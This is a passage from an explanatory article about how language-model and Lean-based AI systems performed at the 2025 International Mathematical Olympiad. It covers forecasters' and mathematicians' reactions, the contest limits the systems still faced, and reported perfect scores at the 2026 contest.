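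After OpenAI's announcement, Burnham said he was "pretty happy" with his predictions but had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon. He had a fair excuse for his 5% forecast, because 2025 P3 was not the kind of hard problem he had in mind. Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem had a similar weakness in 2024, when it excluded the problem that the fewest students solved. A problem's number is a convenient but not very reliable way to define difficulty in advance.

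In his follow-up essay of 7 August, Burnham argued that the medals revealed little about new abilities. Deep Think had already solved a USA Olympiad problem rated 30 for difficulty, and none of the five solved IMO problems was rated above 25. AlphaProof had solved a harder problem, 2024 P6, rated 40, than any the new models solved at the IMO. The contest therefore could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof on hard problems.

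Burnham did see progress in reliability. The models had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, even though no program could check their prose. This concedes more than his title, *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, suggests. Language models had lacked this reliability on the USA Olympiad in March, and a gold medal in 2025 required it. Burnham's conclusion holds for someone looking for new kinds of reasoning, but people forecasting a medal had good reason to change their minds.

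### What mathematicians made of it

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called an AI that could win IMO gold "obviously immensely impressive". But he warned against expecting AI to do research mathematics soon afterwards, because contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem while good research takes months or years. Kevin Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there.

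Gary Marcus argued in 2024 that the future belonged to systems combining neural networks with symbolic methods. OpenAI's model, which used no tools, was a clear setback for that view. Marcus responded that it had scored only slightly better than DeepMind's 2024 systems, and that people were assuming it was more general without direct evidence. His *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* also included an assessment that former Google chief Eric Schmidt's prediction of "world-class" AI mathematicians within a year was "pure fantasy".

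Later evidence made gold look less exceptional and more closely connected to research. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt said that basically every frontier model had reached gold on the latest IMO. He also mentioned a few open problems that AI had helped resolve.

### Which of the four limits remained

The time limit no longer stopped language models. OpenAI's and DeepMind's models finished within the sessions, but we can infer little from their speed about how much computing they used. Tao compared heavy computing to a machine that gives students months or years to work during a four-and-a-half-hour exam. The time limit was still a serious obstacle for systems that searched for proofs in Lean, as ByteDance's late solution to 2025 P1 shows.

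The language models also needed no human translation, because they read the same statements as the students. ByteDance and Harmonic still needed people to translate the problems into Lean. Their systems could translate intermediate results automatically, so little human work remained, but a mistake in the main statement could have made the whole proof worthless.

The same split appeared in geometry, where both Lean systems relied on a separate program while the language models solved 2025 P2 themselves. This was a substantial change from o1, which had solved none of 50 past IMO geometry problems in tests that DeepMind published in February 2025. Burnham called P2 a "total grind" and the AI solutions much the same.

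Every system still failed at hard combinatorics. The language models solved the combinatorics problem at P1, but the contest had no medium-difficulty one like the 2024 snail puzzle. Burnham tried that puzzle six times on the public version of Deep Think, which was not the version that won gold, and it failed every time. Gold would have been much less certain if a similar puzzle had replaced one of the medium problems in 2025.

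According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, each claimed a perfect score of 42 at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the organizers graded both companies' solutions, but it quotes the companies, not the IMO.
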